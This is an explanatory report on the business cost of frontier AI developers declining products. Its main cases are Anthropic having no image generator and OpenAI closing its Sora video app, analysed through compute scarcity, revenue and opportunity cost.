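# Profitable products that frontier AI developers declined, and what it cost them

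## What counts as declining a profitable product, and what could it cost?

Frontier developers, led by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each of these three sells its models through product lines such as a chatbot subscription, a coding tool or an image generator, but none sells everything its models could do. Some frontier developers have skipped, delayed or dropped product lines that earn money for other companies: image and video generation, voice cloning (generating speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording), companion chatbots (sold as friends or romantic partners) and sexual content.

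Anthropic sells no image generator, yet in December 2026 it has the top-ranked public model. On a simple view of the industry, declining profitable products should do lasting damage, because revenue pays for compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models) and more compute makes a more capable model. A company that turns revenue away should therefore have less compute the next year, then a weaker model, and then fewer customers. Hobart (2026) admits in *Understanding Anthropic* that the idea of a lab more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI once sounded like a joke. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the quarter before.

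### The revenue-to-compute flywheel

The industry calls the simple view the flywheel. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes it in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). In her account, a developer invests in compute, using part of it to train a new, stronger model and part to serve customers, since every answer takes chip time. The new model supports better products, which bring in more users and revenue. The revenue pays for a larger order of compute, and the cycle repeats.

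Friar cites OpenAI's own growth as evidence. The company's compute, measured by electrical power, went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold, almost in step, which fits the flywheel, but we can't tell from three years of figures which one drives the other. Revenue may have grown because new chips let OpenAI serve customers who were already waiting, or OpenAI may have gotten the chips because its growing revenue persuaded someone to pay for them.

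Customers supply only part of the money. Developers have to commit to compute years in advance, as Friar notes, so they have to pay before the revenue arrives, and investors fill the gap. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives a sense of the size of that gap. According to press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, the company had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025, so it spent about $2.75 for every dollar it took in. A year later, half-year revenue had reached $16.3 billion and the operating loss had shrunk to $693 million. By then Anthropic had more investors' money than it could quickly use. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, counts $112 billion in cash and another $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz (2026),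 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compares that with the $141 billion raised in total and concludes that the company has spent very little.

Investors pay for expected revenue. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) argues that frontier developers' valuations depend on their keeping durable commercial positions as the market expands. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers at $542 billion or more, over four times the cash it had in hand, and Mowshowitz puts them closer to $800 billion. A company that declines a profitable product therefore loses that product's revenue, and may also lose capital worth many times as much if investors take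 the refusal as a sign of a smaller future market.

The flywheel also gives a reason why a refusal might cost very little. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. A company short of compute cannot serve every product it might sell, and using chips for video leaves fewer for something else. The opportunity cost of compute is the profit those chips would have earned in their next-best use. A product that earns less than this leaves the company worse off, even if it looks profitable on its own. In the second quarter of 2026, by Forlini's figures, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. An image generator that brought in $1.50 per dollar of compute would probably have been a poor use of its chips.

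The essay *Two Anthropics* reports an internal Anthropic claim that the company earns 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of compute as its largest rival. Nobody outside the company can check this figure. If it is even roughly right, it largely explains how a company with a short product list kept up, because Anthropic could earn the same revenue as that rival from about half the compute.

Scarcity can end, though. Friar concedes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay its suppliers for compute even though its customers can leave at any time. When a developer has idle chips on long contracts and no better use for them, declining a product costs it most of what the product would have brought in, whereas the same refusal could cost almost nothing during a shortage.

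### Six kinds of decision

"Declining" a product covers several different acts, which differ mainly in how much the developer has already spent and how much anyone can know about what it gave up.

- *Never building it.* Anthropic sells no dedicated image generator, which the programmer Simon Willison called an obvious gap in its range, as O’Shei (2026), in *Code generation beats diffusion for technical graphics*, reports. Claude, its model, draws by writing code that renders a diagram. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) added a test version of a tool for animated explainers, so the gap is narrower than it first appears. A developer that never builds a product spends nothing on it, and also never learns what it would have sold.
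- *Building it and withholding it.* In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model that worked from a 15-second recording, and limited it to a small group of partners. The development money is gone and no sales come in.
- *Delaying it.* In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said that its hacking skills made it too dangerous for public release. Two months later the company released Fable, a version with safeguards, as Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, recounts. The price of a delay is some months of sales, plus whatever customers rivals pick up in the meantime.
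- *Announcing it and then shelving it.* OpenAI promised an adult mode for ChatGPT, a setting for sexually explicit text chats with verified adults, and later put it aside. A company that does this takes the public criticism and earns nothing.
- *Closing it after launch.* OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora. This kind is the easiest to measure, because the product had real users and real running costs.
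- *Offering it through a partner.* Apple struggled to build a competitive model of its own and agreed in January 2026 to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini, according to DoNews' *Anthropic为什么不做硬件？* (2026), a Chinese column on why Anthropic makes no hardware. Apple is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer could fill a gap in the same way. It would keep the customer and give up part of the profit and some control.

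A decision can move from one category to another, as when Mythos Preview went from being a withheld product in April to a delayed one by June. The same may happen with any product a company is withholding today, so any judgment about what that decision cost is provisional.

### What a refusal can lose and what it can save

The loss from declining a product line is whatever money, users, staff, compute or model quality the developer gives up, minus what it saves. The most obvious loss is profit, which is much smaller than the lost revenue because image and video products use a lot of chip time.

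Lost users are harder to value. Someone who leaves because there is no image tool also takes their other current and future business elsewhere. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes how the company also learns from usage what to improve, and usage helps it judge how much compute to order. But Hobart notes that the heaviest business users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend about 20 times as much a month as business users without it. A company with customers like that could lose many casual users of image tools before the loss noticeably affected its accounts.

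Staff who wanted to work on video or speech may also leave. The limited evidence on Anthropic points the other way. Huxiu's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's strategy, reports that between 2021 and 2023, 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 67 percent at OpenAI, and about eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. A second Chinese article, Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), counts 44 people moving to Anthropic and nine moving to OpenAI, a ratio closer to five to one. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of refusing products, and the prospect of valuable shares could account for much of the difference.

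When a developer declines a product, the valuation at which it raises money can fall by more than the lost revenue. The second Huxiu article puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion and its run-rate revenue above $60 billion, or about $16 of valuation per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, declining a product worth $1 billion a year would lower the valuation by about $16 billion. That is likely an upper limit for most of these products, because investors pay less for revenue they expect to fade.

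The last loss is capability transfer, which occurs when training a model on one skill improves another. If learning to generate video teaches a model how objects move, a developer that skips video may end up with a model that reasons less well about the physical world. But other products can bring the same kind of benefit. The first Huxiu article argues that coding feeds back into training unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a program works. A developer that moves chips from pictures to code might end up with a more capable model as well as more money.

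Compute is the largest saving, for the reasons above. Declining a product also frees management attention. The first Huxiu article contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which it says had about 300 internal projects under way at once, and argues that the side projects weakened OpenAI's main effort. Refusing also keeps a company out of lawsuits like the one Disney and Universal filed against the image-generator company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. It also protects the company's reputation, which matters most to a developer whose main customers are cautious businesses. A scandal over sexual images could cost such a developer more in lost contracts than the image product earned.

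### Sacrifice and focus

A company makes a sacrifice when it turns down a product because it thinks the product is wrong or dangerous, despite expecting it to earn more than the alternatives. From the outside, this looks the same as focusing, where a company turns down a product because it expects to earn more elsewhere.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is one of the industry's clearest sacrifices, although it concerned permitted uses rather than a product line. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The contract at stake was worth $200 million, about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The wider costs could be much larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told all federal agencies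 to stop using the company's technology, that the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic has warned investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic refused even though the Pentagon had threatened to apply the label before the talks failed.

Anthropic's lack of an image generator looks more like a result of focus. According to the first Huxiu article, the company gave up early on models that handle several media to concentrate on language, and had settled on coding as its core by 2021. Hobart describes a single bet on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute and data; four of the seven founders had worked on the paper that set them out. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early attention to business customers. All three explanations date from 2026, after the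 bet had succeeded, and may overstate Anthropic's foresight.

Anthropic's refusal to carry advertising is a borderline case. It may well be a sincere principle, but it cost Anthropic little, since business contracts bring in about 80 percent of its revenue, by Huxiu's account, and it had few advertising sales to lose. The refusal was also good marketing, and Anthropic bought a Super Bowl commercial to mock OpenAI's plans for ads.

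Companies' statements about their motives do not help much. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety allows it to pursue its business interests aggressively. Mowshowitz finds the reverse in the prospectus, where the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, since a company has reason to stress principle to the public and business focus to investors, whatever its actual motive. Anthropic's legal form leaves room for both motives. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

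This distinction affects how to interpret a low cost. A company that is focusing drops the products it expects to lose little by giving up, so a low cost is almost guaranteed. Because of this selection effect, anyone who averages such cases with real sacrifices will underestimate the cost of refusing a product that would have paid. Anthropic's success without an image generator is good evidence that a developer can skip images when coding pays better, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if images had paid better.

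## What has Anthropic lost by not building image and video generators?

Anthropic has probably lost some consumer users but very little revenue by not building image and video generators. Image tools brought OpenAI and Google millions of new users in 2025, and Claude still has far fewer consumer users than either company's chatbot. But ChatGPT was well ahead of Claude before those tools caught on, and image generation brings in little revenue compared with what businesses pay Anthropic for coding and office work.

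### What Claude can draw

An image generator learns from a huge number of pictures and produces the pixels of a new one. Claude instead writes code that describes a drawing, such as the position and colour of each line, and the user's browser draws it. According to Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude builds diagrams, charts and interactive visuals from HTML, the language of web pages, and SVG, a format that stores shapes as text, but does not make photos or illustrations. Engadget's *Claude can now generate charts and diagrams* reports that Anthropic was quick to say at the launch that this was not image generation. The feature lets Claude show someone how to fold a paper plane, for example, which it could previously explain only in words.

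Drawing with code suits office documents. Every word and number in a chart remains text, so a user can correct one number without redrawing the rest. Anthropic doesn't need a second model, because the language model it already sells for programming writes the code. The method works poorly for anything that is hard to describe as shapes, such as a face, a landscape or a realistic photo of a product.

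Two other products use the same method. Anthropic's *Claude Design* describes a tool that turns a written request into a one-page document, an app mockup or a clickable prototype. Claude can pass requests for finished marketing pictures to Canva or Adobe. In October 2026, Anthropic began testing Claude Motion, a tool for making animated explainers, with business customers. It writes code that animates text, charts, shapes and images, and users can download the result as a video file. It uses no video model, so it doesn't generate footage or artificial people. Anthropic suggests that users who want those open the animation in Runway, Luma AI, HeyGen or another specialist program. The company has therefore filled part of the gap through partners, who earn the money from pictures and also pay to generate them.

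SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic would mark Claude's output to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The listed formats include JPG and PNG, but producing these files doesn't require an image generator, since a program can save a bar chart as a PNG. Anthropic has not launched an image or video generator since then. It added shared whiteboards, spreadsheets and dashboards on 10 November (*Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data*, 2026), and its *Release notes* for the rest of that month list a meeting assistant and a way to install Claude's creations as desktop apps, but no such generator.

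### Why Anthropic stayed with text

Anthropic's leaders have said little in public about this choice. Their few remarks come from interviews about other subjects, and most concern business customers.

Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who became Anthropic's chief product officer in 2024, has spoken most directly about this choice. In The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products* (2024), the interviewer asked how he had weighed joining an industry that many artists regard as theft. Krieger answered that Claude takes in text and images but produces only text, partly because of the company's research focus and partly its product focus. He said this raised fewer "thorny questions" than producing realistic images, Hollywood-style video or music, and called it a strong reason for joining. But he arrived after the company had made the choice, so he was explaining its appeal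 to him rather than the founders' reasons for it.

In the same interview, Krieger discussed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had just started generating images of almost anything, including Kamala Harris with a machine gun. He found it close to a free-for-all, but he half believed that such pictures might teach people not to trust photographs. Although Anthropic kept to text, authors were already suing it for using their books in training, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

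Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given both a business reason and a principled one for not building image and video generators. In January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*, Anthropic had no plans yet for image or video generation because most of its business customers did not need it. In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether Anthropic had bet on coding and business customers because of its values or for business reasons. Amodei replied that a company should pick a business model that doesn't conflict with its values, according to the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He argued that consumer products reward engagement and even addiction, and gave the "slop" from AI video models as an example. The bet had paid off by then, which makes it easier to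 present as a principle.

The other two leaders on record don't address images directly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told an interviewer that the company had turned in late 2024 from chatbots to complex tasks such as research and programming, as The Decoder's *Anthropic has moved away from chatbots to focus on complex tasks* reports. Scott White, who leads the Claude product, told Tom's Guide's *'AI is giving people professional superpowers'* that helping people with harder problems had been the "most critical path". Both remarks imply that work on images would take researchers away from code, but neither man estimated the cost of an image model or mentioned the chips it would need.

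The policy has a safety benefit, whether or not safety motivated it. In an update on child protection, Anthropic pointed out that Claude cannot make sexual abuse imagery of children or fake intimate pictures of adults because it has no image or video output, but the company did not give this as the reason for the policy. Of the three possible motives, the focus on business customers has the best support. It is the only one that Amodei has tied directly to image and video generation, and he did so before Anthropic's business took off.

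### What pictures brought to rivals

OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. ChatGPT had made pictures since 2023, but the new version followed instructions much better, and people used it to redraw family photos in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. Six days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in one hour, which had taken five days when it launched in 2022. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said more than 130 million people had made more than 700 million images in roughly the first week.

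The new image tool's effect on ChatGPT's total weekly users is harder to measure. OpenAI announced 300 million weekly users in early December 2024, 400 million in late February 2025 and 500 million on 31 March. The first increase of 100 million took about eleven weeks and the second less than six, so growth roughly doubled in speed. But the tool was available for only the last week of the second period, and companies choose when to announce round numbers. The tool probably explains some of the acceleration, but these figures cannot show how much.

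OpenAI also loosened its rules at the launch. Its head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing specific real-world harms. Altman presented this as a new high point in creative freedom. A developer as cautious as Anthropic would probably have kept stricter rules and had a smaller surge. It would also have needed enough chips to meet demand. Altman said OpenAI's were "melting", and the company limited how many images people could make and delayed the tool for free users.

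OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week across its products, up from 700 million in that first week.

An image generator can hurt its developer's share price and reputation, as Google found in February 2024. Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google stopped it from drawing people. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4 percent the next Monday and recovered within weeks. The embarrassment lasted longer, and Quartz later listed the pictures among its examples of chatbots going wrong. Google let Gemini draw people again about six months after the pause, starting with paying customers.

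Any harm from the pause was gone by the following year. Google released an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana in late August 2025, and Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, reported 23 million first-time users in about two weeks. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and those first-time users equal a little over a tenth of the increase. The editor's full share was probably larger, since people kept arriving after the first two weeks, but Google was also promoting Gemini through its phones and search engine.

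None of these figures measure revenue from the images. The best measure of the stand-alone market is Midjourney, which sells little besides image generation and has a small staff and no outside investors. In their lawsuit, Disney and Universal put its 2024 revenue at $300 million. Judging by OpenAI's volume, the market may be larger. If each of its 4 billion weekly images brought in one cent, the company would earn about $2 billion a year. The true sum may well be lower, because many of those images come from people on free plans or on subscriptions they would have bought anyway.

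### Anthropic's accounts without pictures

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second, when the company made its first operating profit. The prospectus only covers the period through June, but press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate at which Anthropic takes in Midjourney's annual revenue in less than two days.

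This comparison makes the decision look cheaper than it was at the time. Half of Midjourney's 2024 revenue, or $150 million, would have added about 13 percent to Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2025. That is a substantial amount for a young company to pass up, though a newcomer could hardly have expected to earn as much as the market's best-known specialist. The money would still have bought few extra chips, because investors were then paying for most of Anthropic's spending and generating the images would have used up part of the revenue.

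Anthropic's profit depends on what one counts. The company reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it an accounting effect. Some investors held notes that convert into shares, and the value of what Anthropic owed them rose with the company's value. Excluding that charge and several others, including pay in shares, Tully calculates an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue. Mowshowitz gives a margin of 11 percent on a similar basis for the third quarter. The business also generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half and spent only $482 million of it on equipment and other long-term assets.

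Investors put another $65 billion into Anthropic in late May 2026, although the flywheel argument suggests that the lack of image and video generators might have kept them away. A few days later, Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, who expected the share sale to show whether investors thought of AI as a consumer business or a corporate one.

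In October Tully reported that the share sale was expected to raise about $100 billion and value Anthropic at $1.8 to $2 trillion. Anthropic began presenting the shares to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. An expected valuation that high gives little sign that investors would pay less for the company because it sells mainly to businesses. Tully's main doubt was whether revenue could outgrow its enormous compute bills.

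Anthropic's growth came from customers who had little use for generated pictures. By Tully's count, 11,900 organisations now pay it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Anthropic's rise was the immediate trigger for OpenAI telling its staff in March 2026 to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

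### Did pictures decide the consumer market?

Among consumers, Anthropic is a distant third at best. Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform." According to MediaPost, Emarketer forecasts that 5.4 percent of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 27.4 percent for Gemini and 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, nearly seven times Claude's share. These shares overlap because one person can use several chatbots.

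Anthropic may have missed two rare moments when large numbers of people were choosing a chatbot, because Claude had nothing comparable to ChatGPT's image generator during either of the 2025 surges. Making pictures gives people who have no code or reports to write a reason to try a chatbot, and their friends see the results. Many of those who came to ChatGPT for a cartoon of their family probably stayed to ask about recipes and homework, since OpenAI's figures show that people use ChatGPT more as the months pass.

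ChatGPT's lead over Claude began with text, which counts against this explanation. By November 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, though it had offered image generation for only a few weeks and only to paying customers. Anthropic had opened Claude to the public that July, in just two countries. By the time OpenAI launched its better image generator in March 2025, ChatGPT had at least 400 million weekly users. The earlier, weaker image tool may have contributed to that growth.

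Other companies' experience also suggests that image generation matters less than the surges imply. Microsoft offered free images from OpenAI's DALL-E model in its Bing chatbot from March 2023, before ChatGPT could generate them, but Bing remained far behind ChatGPT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's American app chart with a chatbot that could not generate images. Google did gain from Nano Banana, but it could promote Gemini to people who already used its phones, browser and search engine, whereas Anthropic has no such channel.

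Claude also lacked more basic features. In the January 2025 interview, as The Decoder summarises it, Amodei promised that Claude would get web access "relatively soon" and would be able to store conversations. Higher usage limits had to wait for new data centres with Amazon's chips. If an image tool had attracted a surge of users like the one ChatGPT saw two months later, Anthropic could not have served them. The company also had few people to spare for a consumer product. In 2024, Krieger compared Anthropic to a crab with one oversized claw for research, telling The Verge that only a little over 100 of its more than 700 employees worked on products.

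Anthropic's leaders seem to have accepted early that ChatGPT had the consumer market. In the *Mike Krieger* episode of Lenny's Podcast, Krieger did not dispute the host's suggestion that ChatGPT was winning among consumers. He saw room for several important AI companies and wanted Anthropic to work out what it should become without wishing it were one of the others.

Anthropic did have some chance with consumers. When Claude gained the ability to draw charts, Engadget described it as enjoying new popularity among regular people. In the Bloomberg interview, a speaker says the consumer side is "starting to go fast" without much effort from the company. The transcript attributes the remark to the interviewer, but the speaker says "we" and is evidently from Anthropic. If Claude can attract consumers without much effort or image generation, it could presumably have attracted more with both. A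 good image generator in 2025 might have added a few percentage points to Claude's share of American internet users, but it probably would not have brought Claude level with Gemini.

Those extra users would have added limited revenue. Business customers bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which leaves less than $3.3 billion from everyone else in the first half of 2026. If an image tool had doubled that amount, a very generous assumption, Anthropic's total revenue would have been up to a fifth higher, before the cost of serving the new users. People who come for pictures probably pay less than the programmers and analysts who use Claude now. *Augment or Automate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes ChatGPT's traffic as enormous but of relatively low value. An increase of a few percent is more plausible, and even that assumes Anthropic had spare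 chips.

Anthropic could still lose more by not building image and video generators. Its revenue grew by 147 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only 45 percent between the second and third. Mowshowitz blames unpopular versions of Claude, worries about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data, stronger competition from OpenAI, and perhaps a seasonal dip. None of these causes is related to image or video generation. But Williams raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. In that case Anthropic would need another source of growth, and a large consumer audience would be an obvious one. It would also have unused chips to pay for, since by Tully's figures it cannot cancel about 70 percent of its $630 billion in compute contracts. An image generator that was a poor use of scarce chips in 2025 could then be worth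 building, but Anthropic would be entering the market years after OpenAI and Google.

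## Why did OpenAI close its video generator Sora?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it was short of chips and expected to earn more by using them for coding tools and business software. Sora was also losing money and users, which made the decision easier. OpenAI announced the closure about six months after launching Sora as a consumer app.

### From launch to closure

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. It became a mass product only on 30 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a phone app built on a better model, Sora 2. Users typed a description and a few minutes later got a ten-second video with sound. They could also record their face and voice once, appear in their own or their friends' videos, and share them in a TikTok-like feed. OpenAI said in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that the app would be free at first, within the limits of its computing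 capacity. Its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded that capacity.

The app required an invitation, but it still reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week. It didn't hold its audience. The Wall Street Journal's *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb that put the peak at roughly a million users worldwide, soon after the launch. Within months the number was below 500,000. Downloads fell by 32 percent in December, when most apps gain downloads, and by another 45 percent in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*.

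Sora also drew objections from Hollywood's trade association and the actors' union over its handling of copyright. OpenAI removed Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness from the app after his estate complained. Some OpenAI employees thought a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand.

Disney nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters. The licence was to run for three years, and Disney also planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, use OpenAI's models in its own products and give its employees ChatGPT. All of this depended on final contracts that the companies had yet to negotiate. By early 2026 OpenAI was testing a business version of Sora that Disney hoped to use for marketing and special effects as early as that spring.

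On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the same week it shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. It also dropped its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI gave outside developers who had built on the model until 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Sam Altman said he had warned Disney's outgoing and incoming chief executives. Many other Disney executives found out less than an hour before the announcement, according to Jin and Toonkel.

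Disney never paid the $1 billion it had planned to invest in OpenAI. That is the largest sum OpenAI visibly gave up, but OpenAI would have had to hand over shares in return. OpenAI also had little trouble raising money elsewhere. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company announced another $10 billion from investors at about the same time, which took its latest funding round above $120 billion. Disney had also intended to buy a range of OpenAI's services, and losing that business may matter more. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reported that those deals were under review.

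### Why a video takes so much computation

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the model's network, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 passes.

A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 pictures. A video model divides them into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a fraction of a second. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with Sora's builders, calls these blocks spacetime tokens. If, for illustration, each block covered 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, a clip of 1280 by 720 pixels would have 216,000 blocks, more than 500 times the number of tokens in the written answer.

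Sora also has to process the blocks many times, because it is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually cleans up the whole clip. If that takes 30 steps, the model processes about 6.5 million blocks for ten seconds of video. It must also compare blocks with one another, so that a ball thrown in one frame lands in the right place in a later one. If it compares every block with every other, a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

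The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in these counts. A leading language model may use far more computation per token than a video model does per block, and many language models now generate long hidden chains of reasoning before they answer. But even after a large correction for this, a short video costs much more to generate than an ordinary chat reply.

Video models are also expensive to train. Sora's researchers were about to start training a new model for ChatGPT when OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled it.

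### What Sora cost and what it earned

The press has quoted two costs for Sora, about $15 million a day and about $1 million a day. The higher figure is an estimate that Forbes published in autumn 2025, and it covers only video generation. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* gives one of the numbers behind it, a guess by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. At that price, $15 million a day pays for about 11.5 million clips. Sora had a million users at its peak, so they would have had to average eleven or twelve clips each per day, more than twice the free allowance of about five that *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports.

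The figure also looks too high compared with OpenAI's other spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4 billion on the compute for serving all its users from August to December 2025, or about $27 million a day. At $15 million a day, Sora would have taken more than half of that, even though ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. Sora might have come close to that figure on its busiest days, but it is unlikely to have stayed there for long. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) still gave the estimate in the present tense in March, when Sora had lost at least half its users.

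The lower figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, where an unnamed person familiar with the matter said that Sora was *losing* roughly a million dollars a day. Several outlets, including The Decoder in *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, reported this as a running cost, although a loss is costs minus revenue. The number rests on one source, and the Journal doesn't say whether it includes salaries or training. It is still the better supported of the two figures, because the source apparently knew the accounts and the number fits how many users Sora had. At $1.30 a clip, a million dollars a day pays for about one and a half clips each for 500,000 people.

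Sora brought in little revenue. The research firm Appfigures estimated that people spent $540,000 in the app in December, its best month to that point, and $367,000 in January. Outlook Respawn puts purchases over the app's whole life at $2.1 million, enough to cover about two days of losses. OpenAI probably lost money on many of these sales, since it charged $4 for about ten extra videos, or about 40 cents each, and each video cost it $1.30 by Mathivanan's estimate.

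These totals leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, the larger source of revenue. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make longer clips, and those paying $200 could use a better version of the model. Most of them presumably wanted ChatGPT anyway, so only fees from people who subscribed for Sora, or stayed because of it, count as its revenue. To close a gap of a million dollars a day, OpenAI would have needed 1.5 million more subscribers at $20, even if they cost nothing to serve. At its peak, only about a million people used Sora each day.

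### "Side quests" and the shortage of chips

A loss of a million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI was losing billions and could have kept funding Sora for longer, but it could not get more chips as easily. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that computing power was scarce for every frontier developer at the time. OpenAI had also begun to worry about the product that made the best use of its computing power.

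The company had already tried to narrow its work once. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", an internal emergency, after Google's new Gemini model impressed users. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI postponed advertising, shopping features and some work on agents to concentrate on ChatGPT. It kept Sora, and the Disney deal came the same month. The article also cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market and OpenAI 27 percent. OpenAI disputed the estimate, pointing out that Menlo invests in Anthropic.

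By March, OpenAI's worry had shifted from Google to Anthropic. Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. She said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", above all for business customers. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which projects to cut. Employees said compute moved unpredictably between teams. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* lists Sora's social feed among the side quests, along with a web browser, shopping tools, a health service and consumer devices.

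OpenAI intended to use much of the compute it took from Sora for coding and business products running on a new model, code-named Spud. It planned to combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its browser in one "superapp" that could write software, analyse data or book travel. The Sora researchers moved to models that simulate the physical world for robots.

Sora is a good example of the opportunity cost of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI took in $6 billion in the last five months of 2025 and spent $4 billion on compute to serve its users, so it earned $1.50 for each dollar spent on that compute. Suppose that Sora used $1 million worth of chips a day and brought in almost nothing. At OpenAI's average, the same chips would have brought in $1.5 million, leaving a profit of $500,000 before other costs. Keeping Sora would then have cost OpenAI about $1.5 million a day, including the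 profit it gave up.

An average can mislead, because the next customer may be worth less than the last. But OpenAI seems to have had plenty of other work for the chips. Greg Brockman, its president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it wouldn't have enough compute even for those.

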